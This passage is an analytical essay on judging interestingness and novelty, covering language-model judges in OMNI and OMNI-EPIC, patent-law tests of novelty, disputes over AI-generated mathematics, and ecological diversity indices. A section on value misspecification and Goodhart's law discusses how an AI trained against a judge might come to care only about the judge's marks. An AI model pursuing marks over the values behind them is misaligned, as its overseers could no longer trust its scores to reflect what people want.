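Few interesting settings limit how many new things an agent can do. An agent in a simulated kitchen could learn to arrange the silverware in endless slightly different ways. Every arrangement is new, and the agent can make progress on each. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* that every formula for interestingness has loopholes like this. They prefer the approach of the American judge Potter Stewart, who declined to define obscenity but wrote "I know it when I see it". Language models are trained on a vast amount of text in which people write about what interests or bores them, so a model might be able to recognise what people find interesting without a formula.

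OMNI chooses which task an agent should practise next. It measures learning progress, which is how much the agent's success rate on each task has changed recently, and gives the fastest-changing tasks the most practice. It then uses a language model to judge which other tasks would be interesting, given what the agent already does well. If the model labels a task boring, OMNI cuts that task's share of practice to a thousandth of what it would have been.

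Zhang and colleagues tried this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the building game *Minecraft*. They labelled 15 tasks from the game as interesting, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks, which were repeats such as collecting two, three or ten pieces of wood. Another 1,023 tasks were impossible for the agent. They also used BabyAI, a grid of small rooms with 1,364 tasks such as finding a ball and then opening a door. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

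| How the agent chose tasks | Crafter: all possible tasks (of 105) | Crafter: interesting tasks (of 15) | BabyAI (of 1,364) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| By learning progress and a language model | 82 | 14 | 8 |

The agent with the language model learned more tasks in total, including more of the boring ones it had mostly ignored. In Crafter, at least, practising what people find interesting seems to have helped the agent learn the rest. An ideal judge that always picked the right tasks did hardly any better than the language model.

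This is strong evidence that the method helped, but weaker evidence that the model has a subtle sense of what is interesting. The researchers had decided in advance that repeats were boring, and it is easy to recognise that "collect seven wood" resembles "collect six wood". The model also did well when the boring tasks combined two others or reworded them. The prompt gave it examples and explained that the agent should learn "as many interestingly different skills as possible". So the researchers still chose the purpose and the reference set, and left the model to decide which differences mattered.

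In a third test, the language model GPT-4 invented the tasks. The agent moved around a realistic kitchen, and GPT-4 suggested tasks such as picking up a knife or slicing a potato, along with code to check whether the agent had succeeded. The agent learned 13 tasks this way. Agents given randomly generated tasks learned 2 with the help of learning progress and none without it. But GPT-4's tasks were probably easier as well as more interesting, since a random task might be to break an egg, put a potato in the sink and then slice the bread. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

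### Worlds written in code

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, went further and let language models write the whole environment. One model reads a few earlier tasks, both successes and failures, and describes a new one. Another turns the description into a program for a simulated world, including the reward. The system then compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. Otherwise, a simulated robot modelled on R2-D2 trains on the task, and the result goes into the archive.

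In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, so the system created a bridge with both, which the robot also learned to cross. After the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the box. The robot completed 16 tasks in that run and failed 6. The check rejected only one task as uninteresting.

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with a version that did not prompt for interesting tasks. The full system produced a significantly wider variety of tasks, but this measurement depended on further background choices. A separate language model turned each task into a list of numbers, and the researchers reduced each list to two numbers and counted how many squares of a grid the tasks filled. The full system also created and solved more tasks that a language model judged interesting. Since it was designed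 to produce tasks that a language model would judge interesting, this result partly shows that the design worked as intended. A study with fifty people tested the system's judgement of whether the robot had completed its tasks, not whether the tasks were interesting. The participants agreed with the system 72.7% of the time.

Later systems have carried the idea into other fields. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), which deals with what an agent should learn next, cites OMNI-EPIC. Gangloff (2026) writes in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that AI agents produce conjectures and research ideas faster than anyone can read them, so language models now usually select which ones to keep. A language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person is called a language-model judge.

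### Do the judges agree with people?

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 12 language models and 63 people with some college mathematics to rate how interesting competition problems were, from 0 to 100. The models' average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings, depending on the model. When the researchers split the people into two halves, one half's ratings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. The best models therefore predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people did, although the study had only 18 problems, including two controls.

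The averages don't show that people disagreed a good deal about each problem, while most models gave nearly the same rating every time. Mishra and colleagues measured this difference by calculating how many points the ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one spread into another. Two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. Mistral 7B, a small model, was 12.4 points from the human spread, and the much stronger GPT-5 was 21.2. A mixture of four models came as close to the human spread as people did to one another, so a designer who wants to capture the range of human tastes may need several models as judges.

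The models' ratings also seemed to conflate interest with difficulty. A person's difficulty ratings accounted for about 47% of the variation in that person's interest ratings. For the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the figure was at least 90%. A model that rates this way might agree with people on a set of problems where the hard ones happen to be interesting, but still recommend long, tedious calculations.

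Agreement between people and a language model can also mean very little. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) asked people and GPT-4o whether images were interesting. They mostly agreed, but mainly because both called almost every image interesting. People asked whether a picture is interesting tend to look for something interesting in it.

Gangloff looks at which theorems mathematicians single out, instead of asking people directly. In Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, contributors list the main results of each file. Other theorems appear on lists of famous results or have names. Given two theorems from the same field, a language-model judge ranked the one mathematicians had singled out above the one they hadn't in 76 to 81% of pairs. It did no worse on papers posted after the model's release, so it wasn't simply remembering papers it had read.

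Gangloff's formula did just as well. It is a weighted sum of 15 features of each theorem, such as the length of its proof compared with its statement and the number of earlier results it builds on, and it ranked the right theorem higher in 78 to 83% of pairs. The judge matched the formula when it was also given the proof, and did better on the lists of famous results because it had learned which theorems people teach. A short list of measurements can therefore predict much of what mathematicians single out, though the weights came from thousands of human choices and the ranking is still wrong about a fifth of the time.

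Both methods struggled with finer distinctions. Gangloff had a language model write duller versions of 1,467 theorems, for instance by weakening the conclusion or covering only a special case. With the most trivial versions removed, the judge ranked the real theorem first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for guessing. The formula scored 33%, compared with 21% for guessing, after Gangloff removed clues from the surrounding text. This is a serious weakness for a program that explores, because it often has to choose between several versions of one idea. The judge was also barely better than chance at identifying important definitions, perhaps because a definition's importance depends on how it is used later.

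Gangloff's main judge model dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. But in Mishra and colleagues' results, stronger models were often worse at matching the spread of human opinion.

### What a machine needs to learn

Even a language model whose judgments of what is interesting matched people's perfectly might choose the wrong lessons for a machine. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice. But in their view it is built around the question "What would a human want to learn next?", and the answer may be different for a program that learns differently and has different knowledge.

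They add that a language model has no special insight into what it could learn next. In an earlier version of the argument, they describe its choices as following "an external social heuristic", meaning that it picks what people would pick without examining the gaps in its own knowledge. They also doubt that it could tell a promising path from a dead end in areas no human has explored, where there is little writing to learn from. They allow that humans and machines might one day share a sense of what is interesting, but see no reason to assume that today's models are close to it.

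OMNI also measures the agent's learning progress, which partly protects it from the language model's mistakes by keeping the agent from spending long on a task that teaches it nothing. The language model can still steer the agent away from a task that would have taught it a lot, and nobody would notice the loss. Crafter is also an easy test, because people designed it around a ladder of tools in which each makes the next possible, so what people find interesting there is likely to match what the agent needs. An AI searching for new materials would be a harder test.

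### Does anyone still need to write the value down?

These problems concern the quality of the judge, which may improve. A more basic argument is that the complexity of human concepts no longer matters much, because models have already learned them from text. A language model asked for "something different to read" is unlikely to suggest a telephone directory, even though nobody gave it a rule against directories.

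Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) applies this to human values in general. Value misspecification means giving an AI a goal that leaves out or distorts what people want. Barnett argues that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI once thought that finding a function that could judge outcomes roughly as people do was an important unsolved problem. He says GPT-4 comes close to being such a function, because it answers ordinary moral questions sensibly, anyone can inspect its answers, and it is cheap enough for developers to use as feedback when they train other systems.

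Barnett largely agrees with a reader's summary of his case. The reader imagines someone in 2000 learning that a 100-line program gives a perfect account of human values. That person could reasonably conclude that values aren't very complex, and that developers could train an AI to aim for whatever the program rates highly. The program that arrived in 2023, somewhere inside GPT-4, is less impressive. It is about as good at understanding human values as a person at the 85th percentile, but nobody had to write it by hand.

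If a language model's output can accurately describe what people value, the description length of those values can't be much more than that of the model, so a larger model sets a looser limit. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, and one commenter estimated that GPT-4 is about a thousand times larger. Yudkowsky traces human values to evolution, which suggests that they should fit within the genome, and so within GPT-4. The commenter would be surprised only if a model much smaller than the genome could represent them accurately.

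The genome is a doubtful measure of the complexity of human values, because people also acquire values from parents, books and neighbours. The comparison is also still some way from a real test. Mistral 7B has about seven billion adjustable numbers and takes up about 14 gigabytes in its usual form, nearly twenty times as much as the genome, and rating competition problems involves only a tiny part of human values. The thesis of complexity therefore still stands, since even the small models are long specifications. Barnett doesn't dispute this, but argues that a long specification is much less of an obstacle when a computer can learn it.

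Yudkowsky answers that understanding a value is different from being moved by it. A successful swindler needs to understand trust, and may understand it better than the victim does. Any very capable AI would learn what people value as part of learning to predict them, whatever its own goals were. On this view, GPT-4's good answers are to be expected, and the hard part is still getting those values into an AI's goals.

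Barnett accepts the distinction, and says he isn't accusing MIRI of predicting that AIs would fail to understand human values. But he thinks a usable function makes the hard part easier. Developers would need to make the AI care about that function's output, rather than get something as complicated as human value into its goals piece by piece. This would be simpler because an instruction that points to a function can be very short.

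The disagreement is then about what training against such a function produces. An AI that earned high marks from the judge might share the values behind the marks. It might instead care only about the marks, or about something else that coincided with them during training, like the AI that Alexander imagined passing every test of curiosity. Sensible answers from GPT-4 can't settle this, because they are evidence about the judge and not about the system it trains. Barnett's argument is a convincing reply to the claim that words such as "interesting" must be defined by hand, but a much less convincing reason to expect that an AI will want what those words describe.

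People also disagree about how accurate the judge has to be. Some of Barnett's critics say that the more powerful an AI is, the more exactly its goal must match what people want, which resembles Carlsmith's argument from Goodhart's law. Barnett replies that humanity can survive without a perfect account of everything it would value on reflection.

### Searching for what the judge likes

Zhang and colleagues write that, by Goodhart's law, any model will turn out to have flaws once a system optimizes against it, and they expected the same of their own judge. If developers trained a task generator to produce whatever the judge rated interesting, the judge might eventually stop being a good guide. The paper's experiments didn't test this, since the agents earned rewards only for completing tasks.

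The recent evidence is indirect, but discouraging. After testing models on problems written by people, Mishra and colleagues had three models write new ones, and removed any that made no sense. People found many of these interesting, but the models judging them were now much worse at predicting which ones. The best judge's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match), and judges that had done well on human-written problems did no better than the others. The sample was small enough that the true correlation could be zero or a good deal higher. Still, these problems were only different from the ones people write, not designed to fool a judge.

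Suppose a system writes a thousand problems and keeps the one its judge rates highest. If ratings follow a bell curve, the judge will rate the winner about 3.2 standard deviations above average. Multiplying this by the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's gives a rough estimate of how far above average people would rate it. The best judge of human-written problems had a correlation of about 0.88, which gives 2.9 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.34 gives only 1.1. The winner would still be better on average than a problem picked at random, but most of the improvement in the judge's ratings would not appear in people's ratings.

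This calculation is optimistic about the judge because it assumes that the judge agrees with people as well at the extremes as elsewhere. A stronger search might find problems that score well only because of a particular weakness in the judge, such as a tendency to treat difficulty as interest, and the top-scoring problem could then be worse than average. The encrypting device in Yudkowsky's objection to compression progress was an extreme case of this, with a formula in place of a judge.

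Zhang and colleagues suggest asking people to rate some of the judge's choices and retraining the judge on those ratings, as often as necessary. This would catch a judge that had begun to favour tedious calculations, provided the raters can recognise an interesting result. They would also have to keep up with the generator, and developers adopted language-model judges largely because people couldn't.

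## What counts as a new invention or a new result

Patent examiners use a written definition to judge whether an invention is new. The United States has employed professional examiners since 1836, and people with a lot of money at stake have challenged the definition ever since. It is therefore a good guide to how detailed a definition of "new" must be before people can use it. Mathematicians and other researchers judge newness mostly by custom, and AI systems now produce results faster than people can apply those customs.

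### One earlier source

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for twenty years from the application. The patent ends with one or more claims, each a sentence that lists the elements of what the inventor wants to protect. A claim to a reading lamp might list a clip, a flexible neck and a sensor that dims the light when the reader stops turning pages.

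Section 102 of the US patent statute, reproduced in fedlexgraph's *Patentability of Inventions*, rules out a patent on anything already patented, described in a printed publication, in public use, on sale or otherwise available to the public before the filing date. Lawyers call this earlier material prior art. An inventor's own publications from the year before filing don't count against them. To reject a lamp with a clip, a neck and a sensor under section 102, an examiner has to find a single earlier source that discloses all three, arranged in the same way. A catalogue that shows the clip and the neck and a magazine article about the sensor are not enough.

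Under the patent rule called anticipation, an invention is not new if it exactly matches the prior art (IPWatchdog, 2017). The prior art is compared with the wording of the claim, so a single narrow example can defeat a broad claim. Two inventors at a metals company claimed a range of titanium alloys containing a little nickel and molybdenum, which they had found to resist corrosion unusually well. A Russian article had already plotted measurements of one alloy in that range, though it didn't mention corrosion. In *Titanium Metals v. Banner* (1985), a federal appeals court held that the alloy was therefore not new. It might have counted as new under Yudkowsky's rule, which treats a thing as new while people can still learn something from it.

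A patent application is compared with an enormous body of earlier work. In *In re Hall* (1986), a single doctoral thesis in a university library in Freiburg, Germany, was enough to defeat an American patent application, because the library had catalogued it and anyone could have asked to read it.

But the test is easy to get around, since changing one element produces something that no single source discloses. In *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood* (1851), the Supreme Court considered a patent on doorknobs made of clay or porcelain. Metal and wooden knobs were old, as was the way of fixing them to the shaft. The Court held that changing the material was the work of a skilful mechanic, not an inventor. The porcelain knob was new only in a superficial sense, like a *Super Mario* level with recoloured pixels.

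### Obvious to whom?

Congress wrote this second test into the statute in 1952. Under section 103, an invention that no single source discloses still cannot be patented if, given the prior art, the invention as a whole would have been obvious before the filing date to a person with ordinary skill in the field.

The Supreme Court explained how to apply the test in *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), a case about a clamp that let a plough spring clear of rocks. A court must first establish what the prior art contains, how the claim differs from it, and how skilled an ordinary worker in the field is, and then judge whether the difference would have been obvious. The Court also allowed indirect evidence, such as commercial success, a long-felt need, and others' failed attempts to meet it. Such evidence helps because almost anything can look obvious to someone who has already seen the answer.

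Together, the two sections and the cases settle all the background choices in the table of bookshelves, plus one that isn't in the table, the size of the step.

| Background choice | How US patent law settles it |
|---|---|
| Items compared | One claim at a time |
| Features and their weights | The elements that the applicant lists; one missing element defeats anticipation |
| Grain | The breadth of the claim's wording: "a fastener" covers a clip, a screw and a strap |
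| Reference set | Everything public before the filing date; for obviousness, only sources from the same field or reasonably relevant to the problem |
| Observer | An imaginary person of ordinary skill on that date |
| Quality required | The invention must be useful, and the application must explain how to make and use it |
| Purpose | Encouraging inventions that people would not otherwise devise or disclose |
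| Size of step | Larger than the imaginary person would have found obvious |

Judges presume that the imaginary person knows all the relevant prior art, which no real engineer does. In *In re Winslow* (1966), the court pictured an inventor at work in a shop with the earlier patents hanging on the walls. Yet the person has only ordinary talent, and the issue in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007) was how much creativity to allow them.

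Teleflex had a patent claim to a car's accelerator pedal that drivers could move closer or further away, with an electronic sensor attached to a fixed pivot. An earlier patent showed an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot, and other sources showed electronic sensors on pedals. The appeals court that hears patent cases required a specific teaching, suggestion or motivation in the prior art to combine such things, and had found none specific enough. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach as too rigid, writing that a person of ordinary skill has ordinary creativity and is "not an automaton". Carmakers were replacing mechanical throttle cables with electronics, so a designer had an obvious reason to add a sensor to an existing adjustable pedal.

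The stricter rule was predictable, and it required judges to point to evidence when they might otherwise have relied on hindsight. But people seldom write down what everyone in their trade already thinks is obvious, so the most obvious combinations could be the hardest to reject. The Court therefore chose to rely more on judgement. After more than 150 years of refinement, the written definition of "new" still depends on what a sensible person would think, although it specifies which person, on what date and with which documents available.

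### Machines that publish and machines that search

AI creates difficulties for both the reference set and the observer. The US Patent and Trademark Office asked for public comments on both in its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Programs can publish far more than people can read. Given 1,000 known parts, there are 166,167,000 ways to choose three of them, and a computer could post the full list online. The artist Alexander Reben's project *All Prior Art* tried something like this by recombining the text of existing patents. Section 102 doesn't require that a person wrote a publication or that anyone has read it. If the list counted as prior art, most three-part inventions would cease to be new, even though nobody had understood them. Courts partly address this by requiring that an earlier document enable a skilled person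 to make the invention before it can anticipate it. A bare list of parts for a new drug would fail this requirement, though one for a bookend might meet it.

The observer, the imaginary person to whom an invention must not be obvious, is harder to define. If ordinary engineers in a field use AI, a combination that a model produces at the first attempt may be obvious to them, even if it would have been surprising ten years earlier. AIPPI, an international association of patent specialists, holds that the imaginary person is a human who uses AI only if the average person in the field would be expected to.

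Treating an invention as obvious if a model would have suggested it seems reasonable, and it fits the purpose of patents described in *Graham*. An invention that anyone could have got from a chatbot for a few dollars hardly needs twenty years of protection as an inducement. But the rule would be awkward to apply. An examiner who wanted to know what a model would have suggested on the filing date couldn't just ask a current one, because it may have been trained on the invention. Even a model from the filing date might give the answer in only three attempts out of ten, and nobody has decided whether that makes the invention obvious.

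The US guidance from November 2025, USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions*, addresses a different question, who counts as the inventor. It classes AI systems as tools that can assist an inventor but can't be one. AIPPI observes that it contains no standard for inventiveness. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026) points out that the guidance binds only examiners and that courts could disagree with it. However, a much older sentence in Section 103 prevents the way someone made an invention from counting against it, so an invention is not obvious merely because a machine helped.

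The office has also started using AI for its own searches. In a pilot programme that began in October 2025, applicants receive an AI-generated list of prior art before an examiner looks at their case. Better searches change which applications succeed, even though the definition of novelty stays the same. The Freiburg thesis was always in the legal reference set, but it could defeat an application only after somebody found it.

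### Ideas that experts rate as new

Scientists have no statute that defines "new", but their usual criteria for creativity closely resemble the patent office's. *Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers commonly require a creative idea to be new, useful and surprising, while the patent office requires an invention to be new, useful and non-obvious. The paper also distinguishes an idea that is new to the person who has it from one that is new in human history. A student who rediscovers a theorem is creative only in the first sense.

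*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, is the best-known test of whether language models can have new research ideas. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to each write a project proposal on one of seven topics, including factuality and coding. A system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style, so that reviewers couldn't recognise the machine's proposals by their prose. Then 79 experts scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing their source.

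| Who wrote and selected the proposal | Average novelty score |
|---|---|
| Human expert | 4.84 |
| AI, with AI selection | 5.64 |
| AI, with human selection | 5.81 |

The AI's advantage was statistically significant, and the study was large and careful by the standards of the field. But the human ideas may not have been the writers' best. Most of the writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average ranked it in the top 43% of ideas they had ever had. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to predict which proposals the other half would like most and least, they were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Language-model judges did even worse.

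The experts rated how new a proposal seemed to them, based on memory and whatever they chose to look up. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi instead asked 13 experts to assume that each of 50 AI-generated research documents might be copied, and to look for the source. The experts found that 24% either paraphrased an existing paper, with its method matching step for step, or borrowed substantially from earlier work without credit. The researchers whose work had been reused confirmed the cases. Plagiarism detection software was little help because the wording had changed and only the method was the same.

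A match of this kind is close to what a patent examiner would call anticipation. The two studies are compatible, because a proposal can seem new to an expert who hasn't seen the paper it repeats. But they suggest that reviewers' impressions are weak evidence of historical novelty, at least for a system trained on far more text than the reviewers have read.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned proposals from the first study to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a four-page paper about it. Expert reviewers again scored the work blind. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every main measure, including novelty, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

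The fall in novelty is strange if novelty is a relation between an idea and the earlier literature, because the literature had hardly changed and the researchers mostly kept to the proposals. Perhaps a finished paper makes it easier to see when an unusual description hides an ordinary method. Reviewers may also find it hard to call something new once they know it doesn't work. Patent law judges usefulness and novelty separately so that a failure on one doesn't affect the other, but a reviewer may well let one influence the other.

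### Open on one website

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Bloom called the announcement a "dramatic misrepresentation", a phrase that Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* repeated the following year. He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he personally didn't know of a paper with a solution, and Weil deleted the post.

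The mistake came from an unstated reference set. Bloom used "open" to mean that one well-informed person had not read of a solution, but readers of the announcement took it to mean that no one had ever found one. The searches turned up existing solutions rather than new ones, but they were still useful, since a solution that the keeper of the list has missed is almost as inaccessible to everyone else as no solution at all.

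Mathematicians have since become more careful about the labels. Terence Tao and others set up a public page that sorts AI contributions to Erdős problems by what the AI did. It lists proofs of results with no known earlier solution separately from proofs of results that turned out to have one. It also has separate lists for literature searches that found an existing answer and for work that builds on a partial answer. Storyboard18 reports that assessments from early 2026 made the same division, crediting AI with autonomous progress on some problems and with finding relevant earlier research on others. Many of the successes were on obscure problems that a standard method could solve once a person or an AI took the time to try it.

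Judgments about whether a result is new can change after the fact. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved the statement in Erdős Problem 281. A reader then noticed that it follows quickly from two older theorems, one from 1936 and the other in a book from 1966. Erdős was an author of the 1936 theorem, yet he and Ronald Graham had listed the problem as open in 1980. The model used a different approach, so its argument may have been new even though the answer was, in a sense, already available. A patent examiner would say that no single source anticipated the result and would then have to ask whether combining the two was obvious, which it probably wasn't if Erdős missed it.

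A judgment that something is new is always provisional, because it means only that nobody has found an earlier case. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five problems listed as open already has an answer, and that a search finds such an answer 70% of the time. Out of 100 problems, 80 have no answer, and the search will miss the answers to 6 of the other 20. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that an answer exists is therefore 6 in 86, or about 7%. Because this chance depends on how thorough the search was, a label such as "no earlier solution found" should include a description of the search.

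### New theorems with old ideas in them

There is little doubt that a solution to a famous problem is new, because hundreds of specialists would have heard of an earlier one. By late 2026 AI had solved several such problems. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. It also included a proof that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions, which gives a negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers. Nobody had proved either result before, and the disputes of 2026 were about whether the ideas in such proofs were new as well.

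The argument over what counts as a new result had begun by May, when OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. In a commentary shared on Slashdot, one mathematician complained that the paper did not properly cite closely related ideas in the literature. The argument grew much louder in August, after OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In its first press release, OpenAI described problems on which there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that experts found two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, and that OpenAI later corrected the wording.

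One of the two improved the best known limit on how tightly balls can pack together in spaces of very many dimensions. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, says he was deeply impressed by the result. But the paper presented as its first innovation a step that Miller and a collaborator had included in a paper they posted in 2016. The step applies a standard tool called the Mellin transform to a certain family of functions. A Google search for the obvious three or four words returned the 2016 paper first, though an hour later OpenAI's document had taken its place.

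Miller thinks the model must have learned the step from his paper in training. Independent rediscovery could also explain the similarity, since the tool is well known, and it would be difficult to tell which happened. We can at least ask a human author what they had read. A language model has been trained on so much text that it is very hard to show a result is new to the model, so the personal sense of creativity is of little use here.

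The other disputed result answered a question about groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is "sofic", meaning that simpler, finite objects can approximate it in a certain way. OpenAI's model showed that at least one group is not. The key step in the proof combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both, called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies groups, was less impressed once he had read it as he would a human's paper. He blamed the publicity rather than the paper, where he thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give credit.

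Howlett attributes such results to a superhuman patience for assembling pieces rather than a profound leap. That may be a fair description of the method, but it is a poor reason to call the result less than new. Most human inventions are combinations too, as the Supreme Court noted in *KSR*. The test in patent law is whether a skilled person would have found the combination obvious, and there is good indirect evidence that this one was not. The later of the two papers had been available for seven years and specialists badly wanted an answer, yet none of them had combined the two.

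The reference set can even include unpublished work. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. A dispute over credit followed. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company said that de-identified data from other researchers' use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the two approaches looked different. A private conversation is not prior art under section 102, because it was never available to the public. But researchers who had spent months on a problem would probably think it should be taken into account.

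### Checking 722 manuscripts

A week before OpenAI's largest release, an advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study proposed rules in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group asked AI companies to scour the literature for ideas related to those in each proof, and to cite the papers that introduced them even if the model had found the ideas independently. This sensibly avoids the question of whether the model got the ideas from those papers. Credit goes to whoever published first, as in patent law, where prior art defeats a claim even if the inventor had never heard of it. The group also asked companies to document how they chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model had failed to solve.

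On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, it had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The number of new results depends on what counts as one. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

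Most of the checking was for correctness. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). An AI checking system later found a mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, though the main conclusions survived (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026).

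Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show that the result is new. Lean would accept a correct proof of Pythagoras's theorem as readily as a proof of a new theorem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives details of the Lean proofs, the computing time and the number of problems attempted, but describes no procedure for checking whether the ideas were new. OpenAI promises better citations in future releases.

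Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, note that the papers can be hard to understand or have incomplete citations, and they invite students, professors and enthusiasts to help revise them. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) searches the release for new mathematical tools that other mathematicians could use elsewhere, and judges how novel each one is. These judgments are provisional and depend on the literature searched. A theorem's statement is fairly easy to look up, but an idea inside a 200-page proof may have appeared before in another field under another name, so a search for earlier versions of a tool is likely to miss more than a search for earlier versions of a result.

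One paper in the release shows how far the novelty of a result can differ from the novelty of its methods. The Riemann zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are spaced, and the model proved that it has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of that region. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called it a very strong intermediate result that no one had imagined proving without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. Under "originality", they quote another reader's verdict of "nothing much", followed by a question mark. The paper does prove a new sieve, a tool for counting primes and similar numbers, but it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

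## Measuring the diversity of species

Ecologists have been trying for decades to express diversity as a number, because they need to know whether a reef or a forest is losing its variety of life. They now have dozens of formulas, and which of two places counts as more diverse often depends on the formula used. In 1971 the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert called species diversity a "nonconcept" because of such inconsistencies.

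### Rare species and common ones

Suppose pond A has ten species. One makes up 91% of the animals, and the other nine make up 1% each. Pond B has three equally common species.

The oldest measure, species richness, simply counts species, so A scores 10 and B scores 3. Shannon entropy comes from information theory and measures how uncertain an observer should be about the species of the next animal:

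entropy = −(sum of *p* × ln *p*)

Here *p* is each species' share of the animals. The entropy is 0.50 for A and 1.10 for B. The Simpson index, the sum of *p*², is the chance that two animals picked at random belong to the same species. It is 0.83 for A and 0.33 for B, and a lower figure means more diversity. A is therefore more diverse by richness, while B is more diverse by entropy and the Simpson index.

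Hill (1973), in *Diversity and evenness*, showed that all three are versions of one formula, whose values ecologists now call Hill numbers:

*D* = (sum of *p*^*q*)^(1/(1−*q*))

The user chooses *q*, which sets how much rare species count. When *q* is 0, each share becomes 1, so a species with one animal counts as much as a species with a million. When *q* is 2, a share of 0.01 becomes 0.0001, and A's nine rare species together contribute only 0.0009 to a total of 0.829. The formula is undefined when *q* is 1, but as *q* approaches 1, its value approaches *e* raised to the power of the entropy.

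| *q* | What the number reflects | Pond A | Pond B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every species equally, however rare | 10 | 3 |
| 1 | Each species in proportion to its share | 1.65 | 3 |
| 2 | Mostly the common species | 1.21 | 3 |
| Infinity | Only the commonest species | 1.10 | 3 |

The ranking flips when *q* is about 0.57.

Every figure in the table is an effective number, meaning the number of equally common, completely different species that would be just as diverse. This gives percentage changes a clear meaning. In the slides *Measuring diversity: the axiomatic approach*, Leinster asks what it means to say that biodiversity has fallen by 20%. If an island loses eight of its sixteen equally common species, its entropy falls by 25% and the chance that two random animals belong to different species falls by only 7%, but its Hill number falls by half, whatever *q* is.

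Hill's formula leaves the choice of *q* open. The economists Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, complain that nobody has explained what *q* stands for, or on what grounds to prefer one value to another. They suggest asking instead how many species a visitor would expect to see in a given number of random sightings. After ten sightings, the visitor would expect to have seen 1.9 species at pond A and 2.9 at pond B. After a hundred, the figures are 6.7 and 3. Pond A overtakes pond B at about 25 sightings, so a tourist with one afternoon would expect to see more species at B, and a researcher with a whole summer would expect to see more at A. This approach replaces *q* with a number of sightings, which depends on the observer and the purpose.

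The problem is common in real data. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, recommend plotting *D* against *q* instead of picking one value. A Caribbean reef had three fewer species of coral in 2005 than in 1996, but it had become more diverse by any *q* above about 0.3, because the remaining species were more evenly balanced. At 16 sites on the Norwegian seabed, the curves crossed for at least 53 of the 120 pairs. Leinster and Cobbold reply to Hurlbert that a crossing is informative because it shows how two communities differ. That helps a scientist describe a reef, but an official who can fund only one of two reefs whose curves cross still has to choose a *q*.

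### Six species of barnacle

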